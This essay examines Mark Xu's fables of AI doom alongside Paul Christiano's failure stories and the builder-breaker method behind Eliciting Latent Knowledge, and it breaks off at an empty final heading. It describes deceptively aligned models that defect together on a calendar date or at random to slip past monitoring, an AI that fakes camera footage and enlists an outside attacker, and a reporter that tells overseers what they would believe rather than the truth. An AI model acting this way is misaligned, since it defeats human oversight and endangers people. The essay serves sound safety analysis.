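# Mark Xu's "Less Realistic Tales of Doom" and the use of failure stories in AI alignment

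## What Xu wrote, and the stories he was answering

"Less Realistic Tales of Doom" is a set of nine stories about AI catastrophe by the alignment researcher Mark Xu. He published it on 6 May 2021 on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety post their ideas. AI alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend. People in the field worry that very capable systems with other goals could take control of the future from humans, or kill them, and they have written a fair number of stories about how this might happen. Xu's are among the shortest, at a paragraph or two each. Each opens with "Once upon a time" and closes with a moral of a sentence or two.

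Xu began the post by saying that a realistic tale of doom has to weave many political, technical and economic considerations into a single story, which makes it concrete but leaves out less probable ways for things to go wrong. He wanted to cover some of these, and he asked readers to treat the results as "fables, not stories". A fable in this sense is a short, stylized story that isolates one cause of catastrophe and states it as a moral. In one, AI systems that had seemed safe strike together at the turn of the year 2100, and in another, a government conquers the world with AI that obeys it perfectly.

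Around the start of 2021, Xu was doing research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, with Evan Hubinger as his mentor. Most of what he posted that spring was technical. Two days after the fables, for example, he posted an argument that a common way of training models favors deception. By December he had moved to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that launched on 27 April 2021, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. ARC's job advertisement, *ARC is hiring alignment theory researchers*, lists only two research staff, Xu and the founder, Paul Christiano. Christiano had previously run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, and he wrote the best-known stories of the kind Xu was trying to supplement.

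A *failure story* is a concrete sequence of events by which AI development ends in catastrophe. A *threat model* is more general, and one threat model will usually fit many different failure stories. LessWrong uses a definition from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, in which a threat model ideally includes an account of how people get to AGI (AI with roughly human abilities across the board) and an account of how AGI then leads to existential catastrophe.

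An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It is *deceptively aligned* if it behaves well in training only because doing so serves a different goal later. Ordinary testing has a decent chance of catching a misaligned system that misbehaves openly, but a deceptively aligned system passes the tests.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People mean different things by a "fast" takeoff. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread from the spring of 2021, Christiano defined takeoff as fast if the economy starts a one-year doubling before it has finished a four-year doubling. He gave this a probability of maybe 25%, but warned that he was making up his numbers on the spot.

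### Christiano's two-part story

Christiano posted *What failure looks like* on 17 March 2019. He starts from the stereotype of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system takes its creators by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thinks failure probably won't look like that. In his version people have already deployed AI widely across the economy before things go wrong, and they go wrong in two ways. (If takeoff were fast enough, he adds, his expectations would move back toward the stereotype, with the same basic problems playing out inside one lab.)

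Part I is about measurement. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many persuasion strategies and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because nobody can quickly score the result. Machine learning is an extremely powerful form of trial and error, so it widens the existing gap between our ability to pursue goals that are easy to measure over short periods and our ability to pursue other goals. Companies eventually maximize profit mostly by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and police forces eventually reduce complaints by suppressing them. For a while people notice these problems and fix the measures, but the system grows too complex for human reasoning to manage the repairs. People then leave the repairs to trial and error too, which again pursues something measurable. By then,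 any large attempt at reform runs into the combined optimization of millions of systems with simple goals, and a state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for some time. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

Part II is about what survives training. Developers train a model by searching over an enormous number of policies (ways of deciding what to do) and keeping those that score well. Some of these policies might seek influence. Once such a policy understands the world well enough, it will score well too, since doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Developers therefore can't use the score to distinguish it from a policy that simply does what they want, and adding a careless test for good behavior just rewards looking good. In the terms used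 above, the policy is deceptively aligned. After deployment, these systems make themselves useful and look innocuous. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes money and disappears, and people deal with it. If they deal with small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would scare them into a proper response. Meanwhile, society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. An influence-seeking system then has more to gain from its position after a collapse than from continuing to cooperate. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster causes a few systems to fail, which makes the shock larger and causes more to fail, in the scenario called "going out with a bang".

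Part II depends heavily on how often training would produce influence-seeking policies, and Christiano says he doesn't know. One reason to worry is that a wide variety of goals lead to seeking influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. On the other hand, training modifies policies gradually, so a model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He doesn't find this fully reassuring, because if the model still understood the goal imperfectly by then, seeking influence slightly more would improve its score just as well as understanding the goal slightly better. Overall, he finds it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default.

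Christiano's story is realistic in that it describes the most probable cases in which people try to make their AI safe and fail anyway. He concedes near the end that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", and he explained in the comments that his median expectation was for people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The post is also fairly abstract. A later reviewer on the forum liked it but agreed with other readers that it had few concrete details.

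More detail would not necessarily have made Christiano's story more realistic, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell their own failure story in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and discuss their choices in *Why did you pick this setup?* on its companion website. They argue that a story written to resemble real history would be full of unexplained details that struck readers as weird, and they describe the one they chose as "more plausible, and thus less realistic". So the contrast in Xu's title is one of degree. Christiano's story and Xu's fables are all simplifications, but only Christiano tries to stay near the most likely path.

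### One story or many

Two years before Xu's post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime contributor to the forum, made the case for something like it in the comments under Christiano's post. He objected that AI risk is "disjunctive" enough that a single scenario, even a broad one, might not capture most of the probability. He listed five further scenarios that Christiano's story left out or didn't emphasize.

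The entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* on the Effective Altruism Forum explains the term. In a disjunctive model, disaster follows if *any* of several conditions holds, so the probability of disaster is at least as high as that of the likeliest condition. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 3% chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. A story about one route, however well told, covers only 3 points of that, and a critic who proved that route impossible would only bring the total down to about 24%. But this depends on each route really having a 3% chance. It's easy to list ten ways for the world to end, and if most of them have a one-in-a-million chance, they add almost nothing to the total.

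Christiano replied that two of Dai's five scenarios were risk factors, which would make his own story worse without changing its outline. He regarded the other three as separate problems that had little to do with intent alignment, the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operators want. He also defended telling one story. He thought it particularly important to understand what failure looks like under "business as usual", so that people can separate objections to there being any risk from objections to aggravating factors like fast takeoff, war, or people not paying attention.

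This is a good reason for Christiano to have written the story the way he did. A skeptic who thinks fast takeoff is absurd can dismiss the stereotype on that ground alone, but can't dismiss *What failure looks like* as easily. It doesn't show that the story holds most of the probability, though, which was Dai's point. Dai also thought Christiano had misclassified one of Dai's own scenarios, "memetic warfare", in which AI-powered persuasion leaves all humans effectively insane. It looked to him like an extreme case of Part I. He also worried that unless the author strongly emphasizes that a vivid story is one risk out of many, it will stick in readers' minds and they will come to think it's the main or only risk.

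Xu's format addresses that worry fairly directly, because readers of nine incompatible endings are unlikely to take any one of them as the forecast. One of the nine is called "Memetic Warfare", which may or may not be a reference to this exchange.

Sotala (2018) had made this argument before either of them, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*. He complained that most discussion assumed a single plot, in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over. He wrote that focusing too much on this plot makes people likely to miss the alternatives and invites the correct criticism that it depends on many specific details. Sotala was more systematic than Xu. He listed the main variables, such as how large an advantage the AI gains, where its capabilities come from, how it escapes and whether there is one AI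 or several, then combined different settings into four short named scenarios. In one, "The wars of the desperate AIs", many weak systems each attack early because they expect a stronger rival to move first. Xu's fables don't follow a scheme like this, which makes them easier to remember but leaves the reader with no way to tell what is missing.

The view that AI could go badly in many different ways is now fairly standard. A July 2026 overview, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, sorts bad outcomes into categories that aren't mutually exclusive, including catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, and concentration of power in a few hands.

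### The spring of 2021

Other researchers were also publishing failure stories around the time Xu wrote. On 31 March 2021 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch posted "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)". The title alludes to Christiano's earlier title, and "multipolar" describes a world with many powerful actors or AI systems and no single one in charge. On 7 April Christiano posted "Another (outer) alignment failure story". An outer alignment failure occurs when the objective developers train a system toward differs from what they really want.

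Even so, people in the field felt that there were too few such stories. Christiano opened his question-and-answer thread on 28 April, according to the bibliographic record of *AMA* (2021), and set aside 30 April and 1 May for answers, the week before Xu's post. Someone asked why people had written so little about concrete ways for AI to cause an existential catastrophe. Christiano said he wasn't sure, and offered some guesses:

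- Anything concrete is almost certainly wrong. People doubt the value of a story they know to be wrong, so they retreat to vaguer ones that might be true.
- It isn't clear what anyone does with a finished story. Most researchers have some more specific plan for making a difference that excites them more, even if the stories would be useful to a wide range of people, skeptics included.
- Any detailed story written in a reasonable amount of time will look obviously wrong to *someone* with the right background. Authors find this demoralizing, especially if they expect others to treat the mistake as a strike against their whole view.
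- It takes a long time and it's hard.
- Many of the people most interested in futurism expect a very fast takeoff, which leaves less to tell, and they may feel that most of it is already on paper.

Christiano's own stories suffered from the first problem. Another questioner pointed out that he had said they weren't his best predictions, and asked what he would guess had happened if AI did drive humanity extinct. He linked to a story that came close and listed the changes he'd make. In the story, people fix every problem that automated watchdogs can explain to them, leaving only those humans can't understand. In reality, he thought, people probably wouldn't even be using best practices. They would fix the pretty obvious problems and fail on ones that were "still fairly obvious but not quite obvious enough" for institutions to respond to intelligently. Things would keep drifting while everyone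 yelled about it, with no dramatic moment when the AI seizes the sensors.

Calling a story a fable gets around several of these obstacles. Nobody can embarrass Xu by showing that one of his tales is improbable, since he said so in the title, and a tale of about a hundred words doesn't take months to write. But a fable gives very little evidence about what will happen. Its value, if any, is in the mechanism that the moral describes, and readers have to judge for themselves whether that mechanism would work outside the story. The format also does little about Christiano's second guess, that it's unclear what anyone does with a story once they have it.

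The post was moderately popular. By February 2025 it had 113 points (a tally of readers' votes) and 13 comments, and it ranked eighth in *Threat Models (AI)*, LessWrong's collection of posts on the subject. *What failure looks like* had 428 points, Critch's post 282 and Christiano's April story 244. Xu's readers seem to have enjoyed the form, and two of them wrote their own fables in the comments, one about a majority locking in its own bad values and one about competition destroying everything people care about. Another reader was glad to see the fable about AI systems making rigid threats on a "less realistic" list, because it seemed dumb.

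It's harder to find signs of influence beyond that. LessWrong has a separate collection for narratives of catastrophe, *AI Risk Concrete Stories*. Around September 2025, Critch's post was third in it, and Xu's was not among the first 15 of its 44 entries. Around March 2023, a fiction writer published *AI Fables*, a call for short stories that each teach one lesson about AI, and asked readers to link any they knew of. Readers suggested King Midas, the Sorcerer's Apprentice, two novels and a batch of short stories that one of them had written, but nobody mentioned Xu.

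## The nine fables and the argument inside each

Xu lists the fables without grouping them, but they fit fairly well into four groups, depending on whether the trouble starts with deception, speed, bargaining between AI systems, or human choices. Some of the morals follow from their plots, but others leave out something the plot depends on.

### Deception

In "Mayan Calendar", a man named Scott is at a virtual party for the new century. AI runs almost the whole economy, and alignment seems to have been pretty easy. When the year changes to 2100, the party goes dark, and molecular nanotechnology that AI systems developed in secret kills him. Xu's moral is that deceptively aligned "mesa-optimizers" (trained models that pursue goals of their own) might coordinate a defection "acausally" (here, without exchanging messages). Each system would work out which date similar systems would choose, and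 choose the same one. The economist Thomas Schelling described people coordinating this way, as when two friends who have to meet in a strange city and can't call each other both head for the most obvious landmark.

The mechanism is partly plausible, since a system that defects alone will probably fail and so has a reason to wait until others defect too. In Part II of *What failure looks like*, a war or a natural disaster sets off the correlated failure, and Xu's point is that a calendar date might be enough. But the people watching the AI systems can also spot an obvious date and take extra care that day. There are also many round dates, and a system that picks the wrong one would defect alone. The nanotechnology is a bigger gap, because if many systems built it together before the party, they were already cooperating in secret, and the moral doesn't explain how.

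In "One Billion Year Plan", people train their AI systems continuously while using them. A deceptive model can't wait for training to end before defecting, because training never ends. Xu suggests that its best strategy might be to defect at random, with a small probability. People monitor the systems carefully, catch the failed attempts, and give the systems more power over time. After a billion years the systems hold nearly all the power, and they defect, kill everyone and start making paperclips.

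Xu says the probability might be "vanishingly small", given how much value is at stake in the long-term future. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion per year, it is about one in ten million over a century. With eight billion people alive, that is an average of eight deaths a year, fewer than lightning causes. Over a billion years, though, the chance is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 63%. So the moral matters only to someone who gives a lot of weight to the very distant future, and even that person should expect roughly a billion good years first.

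Waiting can't rule out such a risk. After *n* years without a catastrophe, we can exclude (with 95% confidence) only annual rates above roughly 3/*n*, so a thousand years without one are still compatible with a risk of 0.3% per year. But the fable's ending doesn't follow from its moral. Systems that defect randomly and independently produce isolated attempts, which people in the fable had been catching. For all the systems to defect together, they need something like the date in "Mayan Calendar".

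### Speed

"Stealth Mode" is about a company that trains an AI research assistant and considers selling its services, but finds that using it in-house is more profitable. Each version of the assistant speeds up work on the next. By the fourth version AI systems mostly handle company strategy, and by the fifth they run nearly the whole company, which then sets up shell corporations, develops nanotechnology and takes over the world. The moral is that a fast takeoff could come from companies that have good information security and get higher returns from using AI internally than from selling it. Reinvestment speeds up their progress, which looks even faster to outsiders because it is kept secret. Neither claim requires misaligned AI, and Xu never says whether the systems end up serving the company's owners.

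In 2021 this was a guess about incentives. Outsiders still knew so little in 2025 that *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer on governing internal deployment, called its own description of the practice speculative. Companies have disclosed more since then. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites statements by Anthropic that its staff used the Mythos model widely in the later stages of its development, and that a preview version made them four times as productive on average. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists three more models that staff seem to have used before public release: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

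The most detailed figures are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June 2026, coding agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer total hours than humans worked. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each human workday. This count doesn't separate released from unreleased models. But in a post quoted in Liberty's *Living One Model Ahead* (2026), the head of OpenAI's coding product wrote that the Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before it became generally available, and that it had let his team move some plans forward by six months.

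This looks a lot like the fable's first version or two and not much like its fourth. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failing 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

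Researchers disagree about whether companies will stop selling their best models, as the company in Xu's story does. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected public release. One participant mentioned the risk of distillation, where a rival trains its own model on the outputs of the company's model. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes an argument close to Xu's. He says that releasing a model takes a lot of work on safeguards, products and legal questions, which slows down research on the next one, and that a company expecting to get there first will earn far more from superintelligence than from a little extra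 usage now.

A company could also end up in the situation in "Stealth Mode" because it thinks its models are too dangerous to release, a more respectable motive that Xu didn't mention. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people there were debating whether to keep future models internal for that reason. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

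Stealth is the part of the fable that has held up worst. More than two dozen people talked to Mills, and the companies publish figures on their own acceleration. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed legal "speed limits" on AI that improves AI (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor, and Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14 days (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Patel would require companies to have the model in public use during the wait, which would rule out Xu's scenario fairly directly.

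In "Steeper Curve", the surprise happens within a single training run. A researcher invents an architecture that learns far more from the same data, and leaves a fairly small model to train overnight. At around 2 a.m. the model surpasses all human knowledge, then copies itself elsewhere and takes control of the financial system. When the researcher checks it in the morning, its performance disappoints her. Xu's moral is that a model's abilities can improve smoothly during training and still seem to jump, if they improve fast enough. For example, if they double every hour, someone who returns after eight hours sees a 256-fold increase, even though hourly tests would have shown a series of doublings.

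That much is correct, and it suggests an easy remedy: test more often. But the researcher does test the model in the morning, and she finds nothing impressive. Either her test is bad or the model is hiding what it can do, so the story depends on bad measurement or deception as well as the steep curve. It also requires the new architecture to work extremely well on its first trial. New methods more often start out slightly better than the old ones and improve from there, which gives people some warning.

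In "Hardware Convergence", a new chip lets developers train models ten times larger just as other researchers find a more efficient architecture. The resulting model is a hundred times as powerful as the previous best. It spreads across the world almost immediately, because many services already run on models that their owners can swap out at once. A subtle misalignment that researchers couldn't detect spreads with it. The moral is that AI's influence may be the product of several processes, so if each grows quickly, AI's influence grows faster than people expect.

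If three such processes, say hardware, training methods and deployment, each double every year, their product, AI's influence, grows by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times a year. A forecaster who tracks only hardware expects influence to grow 8-fold in three years, but it grows 512-fold. A forecaster who tracks total influence sees it grow 8-fold every year, extrapolates, and isn't surprised. The moral is a warning against watching only one input. Xu's plot is somewhat different because two big jumps happen to coincide, which would surprise the second forecaster too.

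Multiplication is also an assumption, because if the processes are steps in a chain, the slowest one limits overall speed and doubling the other two achieves little. OpenAI cautions against reading too much into its own figures for this reason, since research has many potential bottlenecks and overall progress probably won't grow as fast as the number of agents or experiments.

### Bargaining

"Precommitment Races" has no humans in it. An agent called Alice wonders how to deal with agents smarter than itself, and modifies itself to try to destroy the universe if such an agent rejects the Nash bargaining solution. A hundred years later it meets Bob, who has made the same threat to enforce the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and the universe ends. The moral is that agents have an incentive to make commitments that improve their bargaining position, and that the resulting race might cause war.

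Both solutions are rules for dividing the gains from a deal. A bargaining problem consists of the payoff pairs that two parties could reach, plus a disagreement point, which is what they get if talks fail. John Nash's rule from 1950 picks the pair that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's rule from 1975 first finds the most each party could gain without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. It then picks the best reachable pair that gives each party the same fraction of its maximum gain.

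Suppose that Bob and Alice each get 0 if they don't agree, and that the limit of their possible payoffs, written as (Bob, Alice), runs from (0, 10) to (5, 10) and then down to (10, 0).

- **Nash.** On the sloping edge, if Bob gets *x*, Alice gets 20 − 2*x*. The product *x*(20 − 2*x*) is largest at *x* = 5, where it equals 50, and nothing on the flat edge beats that. The solution is (5, 10).
- **Kalai-Smorodinsky.** Each party's maximum is 10, so equal fractions mean equal payoffs. Setting *x* = 20 − 2*x* gives *x* = 20/3, and the solution is about (6.7, 6.7).

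Alice prefers Nash's rule, which gives it 10 instead of 6.7, and Bob prefers the other, which gives it 6.7 instead of 5. Each can also defend its choice as fair. Alice can argue that moving away from (5, 10) means it loses two units for every one Bob gains, and Bob that equal fractions treat both parties alike. If both have bound themselves to their preferred rules, they end up with (0, 0), or in Xu's version with something worse, even though both would have done better with any deal on the edge between the two solutions.

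The example supports Xu's moral better than the plot does. Alice chose a rule a century before meeting Bob, and couldn't have known which rule would favor it. If the problem had been symmetric, the two rules would have agreed and nobody would have died. Neither agent seems to have told the other about its threat beforehand, and a secret threat has no effect on a negotiation. In a real commitment race, each agent would hurry to bind itself visibly before the other could.

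Destroying the universe is also excessive. Suppose Alice instead accepted Bob's demand 74% of the time and otherwise walked away. Bob would average 0.74 × 6.7, or about 4.9, slightly less than the 5 he could get under Alice's rule, so he would gain nothing by holding out. If he held out anyway, both would still average 4.9. Agents clever enough to rewrite themselves might well think of this, but it would help little if they had already committed to something else.

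### Human choices

In "Arms Race", the world's governments agree to ban the use of AI for war. Building AI takes only computing power, which every state already has, and monitoring is nearly impossible. Some countries suspect their enemies of cheating and start secret programs. Researchers then fail to keep powerful systems contained. The moral is that treaties can be violated and that the odds depend on the strength of enforcement, which is close to a truism. The plot shows more specifically that harsh penalties do nothing when nobody can detect the offense. Xu cites Cold War bioweapons as a precedent, and the comparison is a good one because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret program. AI may be easier to monitor than Xu assumed, at least while the largest training runs need data centers that are very hard to hide.

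"Arms Race" is the only fable in this group that needs AI to escape human control. In "Memetic Warfare", the AI systems are powerful and benign, but people with agendas use them to recruit others. Defenses against persuasion prove weaker than the persuasion, and most of humanity ends up permanently allied to some faction. Humans eventually reach the stars as warring splinter groups. The fable's moral is that persuasion tools that change human values and damage human reasoning are also an existential risk.

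For comparison, in experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position out of 100 before and after a conversation, averaging nine minutes, in which the model tried to persuade them. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that a model set up for maximum persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who started out opposed.

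These are large effects for a short chat. They came mostly from models packing the conversation with factual claims, while tailoring the message to the individual added less than a point. About 30% of the claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive setups, compared with 16% on average.

"Permanently" is harder to support. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained for the one model the researchers followed up. A newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested AI against skilled humans and had a longer follow-up. AI beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, but it only tied with coached debaters when limited to human speed and message length. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

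So one conversation with a current model doesn't permanently convert anyone. But Xu's scenario involves years of pressure from many sides, which neither study tested. Each conversation had a single persuader arguing one position, so the results provide little evidence about whether defenses would work or whether rival campaigns would cancel out. The evidence is more worrying on the second half of the moral, about reasoning. In the 2026 study, people were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the two kinds were about equally persuasive.

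"Totalitarian Lock-In" is the simplest of the nine. A country that believes it has a rightful claim to the whole Earth uses very powerful AI, developed by its defense department, to conquer everyone else. Its leaders' values then determine the future. The AI does what it's told throughout, so the story directly supports its moral that bad actors can cause catastrophe even if alignment is solved. But Xu doesn't explain the "lock-in". Past conquerors died and their empires fell apart, so the story needs a reason why AI would make this one last.

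### Two fables from the comments

One reader thought this last fable focused too much on a "sneaky defector" and replied with "Democratic Lock-In", in which enough people cooperate to build AI that follows the coherent extrapolated volition of the majority, meaning roughly what most people would want if they knew more and thought about it longer. Most people turn out to have "really lousy volition". The universe ends up devoted to sports and religion, and the AI gently reprograms the minority who would have preferred something else. The moral is that you, personally, may not be aligned.

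In "Value erosion", contributed by another reader, many groups develop AGI at about the same time, and each AGI tries to help its operators. No war destroys the world. But each group has to spend part of its resources on staying competitive, and groups that spend too little disappear. The share spent on competition therefore keeps rising, until humanity's descendants fill the galaxy and spend nearly everything they have on armies and on producing things to sell. Whether this counts as doom depends on what it is compared with. If 99% of a galaxy with 100 billion stars goes to competition, the remaining 1% is still a billion stars, far more than anyone has now. The commenter claimed only that the future could be much worse than it might have been, and posted the fable because he found it confusing.

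Nearly all of Xu's nine fables depend on somebody cheating, attacking or losing control. "Memetic Warfare" comes closest to an exception, though its factions still set out to convert each other. In "Democratic Lock-In", the problem is the plan itself, which succeeds. In "Value erosion", every group gets AI that works as intended, and things go wrong gradually, as they do in Christiano's Part I. None of the nine has a counterpart to Part I. Xu may have left it out on purpose, since he was trying to cover what the realistic stories had missed, but someone who read only the fables would think that catastrophe requires a culprit or an accident.

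## How a failure story tests a proposal

Christiano guessed that one reason people wrote so few concrete stories was that nobody knew what to do with a finished one. But in *My research methodology* (2021), he described his own work as mostly thinking up a way to train AI safely and then thinking up a story about how it fails.

### The worst-case test

Christiano wanted to rule out AI that strategically deceives its developers and resists correction, which he called "egregiously misaligned". Whether a training method produces such AI depends on facts about neural networks that nobody knows yet, such as how they generalize and how they change as they get bigger. He wanted a method that works however those facts turn out, so he applied a worst-case test and rejected a method if he could tell *any* plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment. He also rejected methods that would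 be too expensive to compete with unsafe ones.

The work goes in a loop:

1. Propose a training method.
2. Tell a plausible story in which it fails. If no story comes to mind, specify the method more precisely, which makes failures easier to find.
3. Add detail to the story to see whether it holds together.
4. If the story contradicts itself or something we know about the world, discard it. If it survives, repair the method or look for another.

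The loop can end well in two ways. Christiano might reach a precise method for which he can't find a failure story, and which would then be ready to build and test in practice. Or the failure stories might generalize into an argument that no method can pass, which would at least show what makes alignment hard. He put the chance of finding a method that passes at 25–50%. That's low for a research program, but he thought the work would go quickly, since it's often easier to think of one way for a method to fail than to predict how it would behave in practice.

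Christiano's simplest example is training on human feedback. An AI predicts what its cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video they would rate highest. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than its raters. It finds a plan that gathers resources in ways they can't follow and uses those resources to show the cameras a fake scene that looks better than any real outcome could. Christiano then suggested details to check that the story made sense. For example, the AI might change some configuration files to open a security hole and send an innocuous-looking email that really enlists an outside attacker. He found no contradiction in the story, so the method failed the test.

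He also said he didn't know if or when this would happen. Companies have trained commercial models on human feedback for years, so a method can fail the worst-case test and still be useful for a long time.

### A story that broke and came back

Sometimes a failure story stops working once detail is added. One of Christiano's examples concerns *imitative generalization*, a proposal for getting AI to use a model of the world that people can understand. Ordinary training selects whichever model best predicts the data, such as the next frame of a video, and that model may be one no human can read. Imitative generalization selects a model that a human finds plausible and can use to predict the data. People could then use the model to work out whether someone is hacking the camera.

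In the failure story, the AI models the world as atoms. It learns to read the video data straight off the simulated atoms of the computer that stores it, and learns nothing else about how atoms relate to cameras or people. Call the atomic facts *L*, the video *D*, and the extra facts linking atoms to things people care about *H*. In simplified form, the search picks the model that maximizes

P(model) × P(*D* | model).

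*L* already predicts the video, so adding *H* doesn't improve the second factor. It can't improve the first either, because P(*L* and *H*) is never greater than P(*L*). If *H* has a one-in-eight chance of being true given *L*, adding it divides the score by eight. The search therefore leaves out the facts people wanted the model for.

Christiano then asked whether this could really happen and found that it couldn't, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world it has to simulate, and no computer can simulate itself down to the atoms. But the story was easy to fix. An AI that can't simulate everything in that detail has to use simpler models for some parts of the world, and those models might be lower-level than human concepts, or just alien to us. The linking facts would still be useless for prediction. He judged that the revised story could probably happen, and went back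 to improving or replacing the method.

### How plausible is plausible enough?

In the comments, Rohin Shah liked the approach but asked how Christiano could tell when a story was compelling enough to send him back to looking for a new method. His example was *iterated amplification*, Christiano's earlier proposal for having AI assistants help people judge an AI's work. Since about 2016, people had been objecting that it seemed unlikely to handle tasks like translation if the people involved knew only one of the two languages. Christiano had recently published a failure story for amplification that looked to Shah like a clearer version of the same objection, and Shah asked why this version was compelling when the earlier ones hadn't been.

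Christiano replied that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", which is a pretty low bar. But he also admitted that he had probably always been able to tell some story about how amplification might fail, and that until mid-2017 he still thought something like it might work without too many big changes. So a low bar doesn't fully answer Shah's question. A researcher can use it to conclude that the current version of a method isn't good enough, but not to decide whether to patch the method or give up on it. Christiano seems to have decided that from his general sense of how hard the remaining problems were.

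Another commenter pointed out that the test depends on how strictly one reads "plausible". If any physically possible story counts, the test becomes ordinary paranoia, and if only fairly likely stories count, it's no longer a worst-case test. Christiano didn't think a firm line was necessary. He was fine with the most plausible remaining failure becoming less plausible over the years, until it's obviously silly.

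Another objection is that the AI systems in these stories are nothing like real ones. No neural network would learn to simulate physics atom by atom or to deduce everything from a list of axioms. Christiano agreed, but he expected powerful models to do some things that resemble logical deduction or physical modeling. If a safety method fails when the AI's thinking is simple, he doubted that it would work when the thinking is complicated, because he had never seen a method that relies on the complications. A bigger, messier network is more likely to have some part that people can understand, but less likely to be understandable throughout. He thought a method was more likely to work for simple thinking and fail for complex thinking, in which case he could start with the simple cases and then move on to the complex ones.

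In his reply, Christiano mostly defends the simple cases as a first test, and he does that well. His argument is weaker as a reason to reject a method that fails them. A method might work because of some fact about how real networks learn, and a researcher who only looks for methods that work regardless of such facts would miss it. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter, and he wanted theoretical and empirical work to go on in parallel.

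The test can also pass an unsafe method if nobody thinks of how it fails. Wei Dai asked why the history of cryptography, where systems with security proofs have turned out to be breakable, didn't make Christiano more pessimistic. Christiano's impression was that theorists can usually describe such attacks in advance, but the people building the systems don't make them a priority. He said he might become more pessimistic if he went through concrete cases where the analysis had been subtly wrong.

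### Builder and breaker

The best-known use of the method is *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report that Christiano and Xu published at ARC in December 2021 with Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Much of the report takes the form of a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible world where the strategy fails, including what the neural network has learned internally. The builder then tries again.

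The running example is an AI that operates the defenses of a vault with a diamond in it. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, so the video looks fine. The predictor may well represent the theft internally, because it had to model the thief to predict the video, but the vault's owners see only the video. They want to train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and truthfully answer questions like "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

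The builder first proposes collecting many cases where people can tell what happened and training the reporter to give the same answers they do, in the hope that it stays truthful in harder cases. The breaker supposes that the reporter instead learns to work out from the predicted video what a person watching it would *believe*, and to give that as its answer. The report calls such a reporter a "human simulator", and calls the one the owners wanted a "direct translator".

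In every training case, what people believe is true, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. When the thief puts up the picture, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is there. Nothing in the training favors the translator, and the training might even favor the simulator if predicting a person's beliefs is easier than translating the predictor's unfamiliar concepts into human ones.

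The builder can respond by having better-informed people, with AI help, label harder cases. The breaker then supposes that the predictor understands things that even these people don't, and that the reporter simulates them instead. The report goes through many more rounds without finding a strategy that survives. Several of them assume that both the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets (diagrams of variables and the probabilities connecting them), the kind of simplification Christiano's critics had complained about. But the human simulator doesn't depend on that assumption, because it requires only that the reporter can model people and that people are wrong in some cases.

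### Sorting the takeover stories

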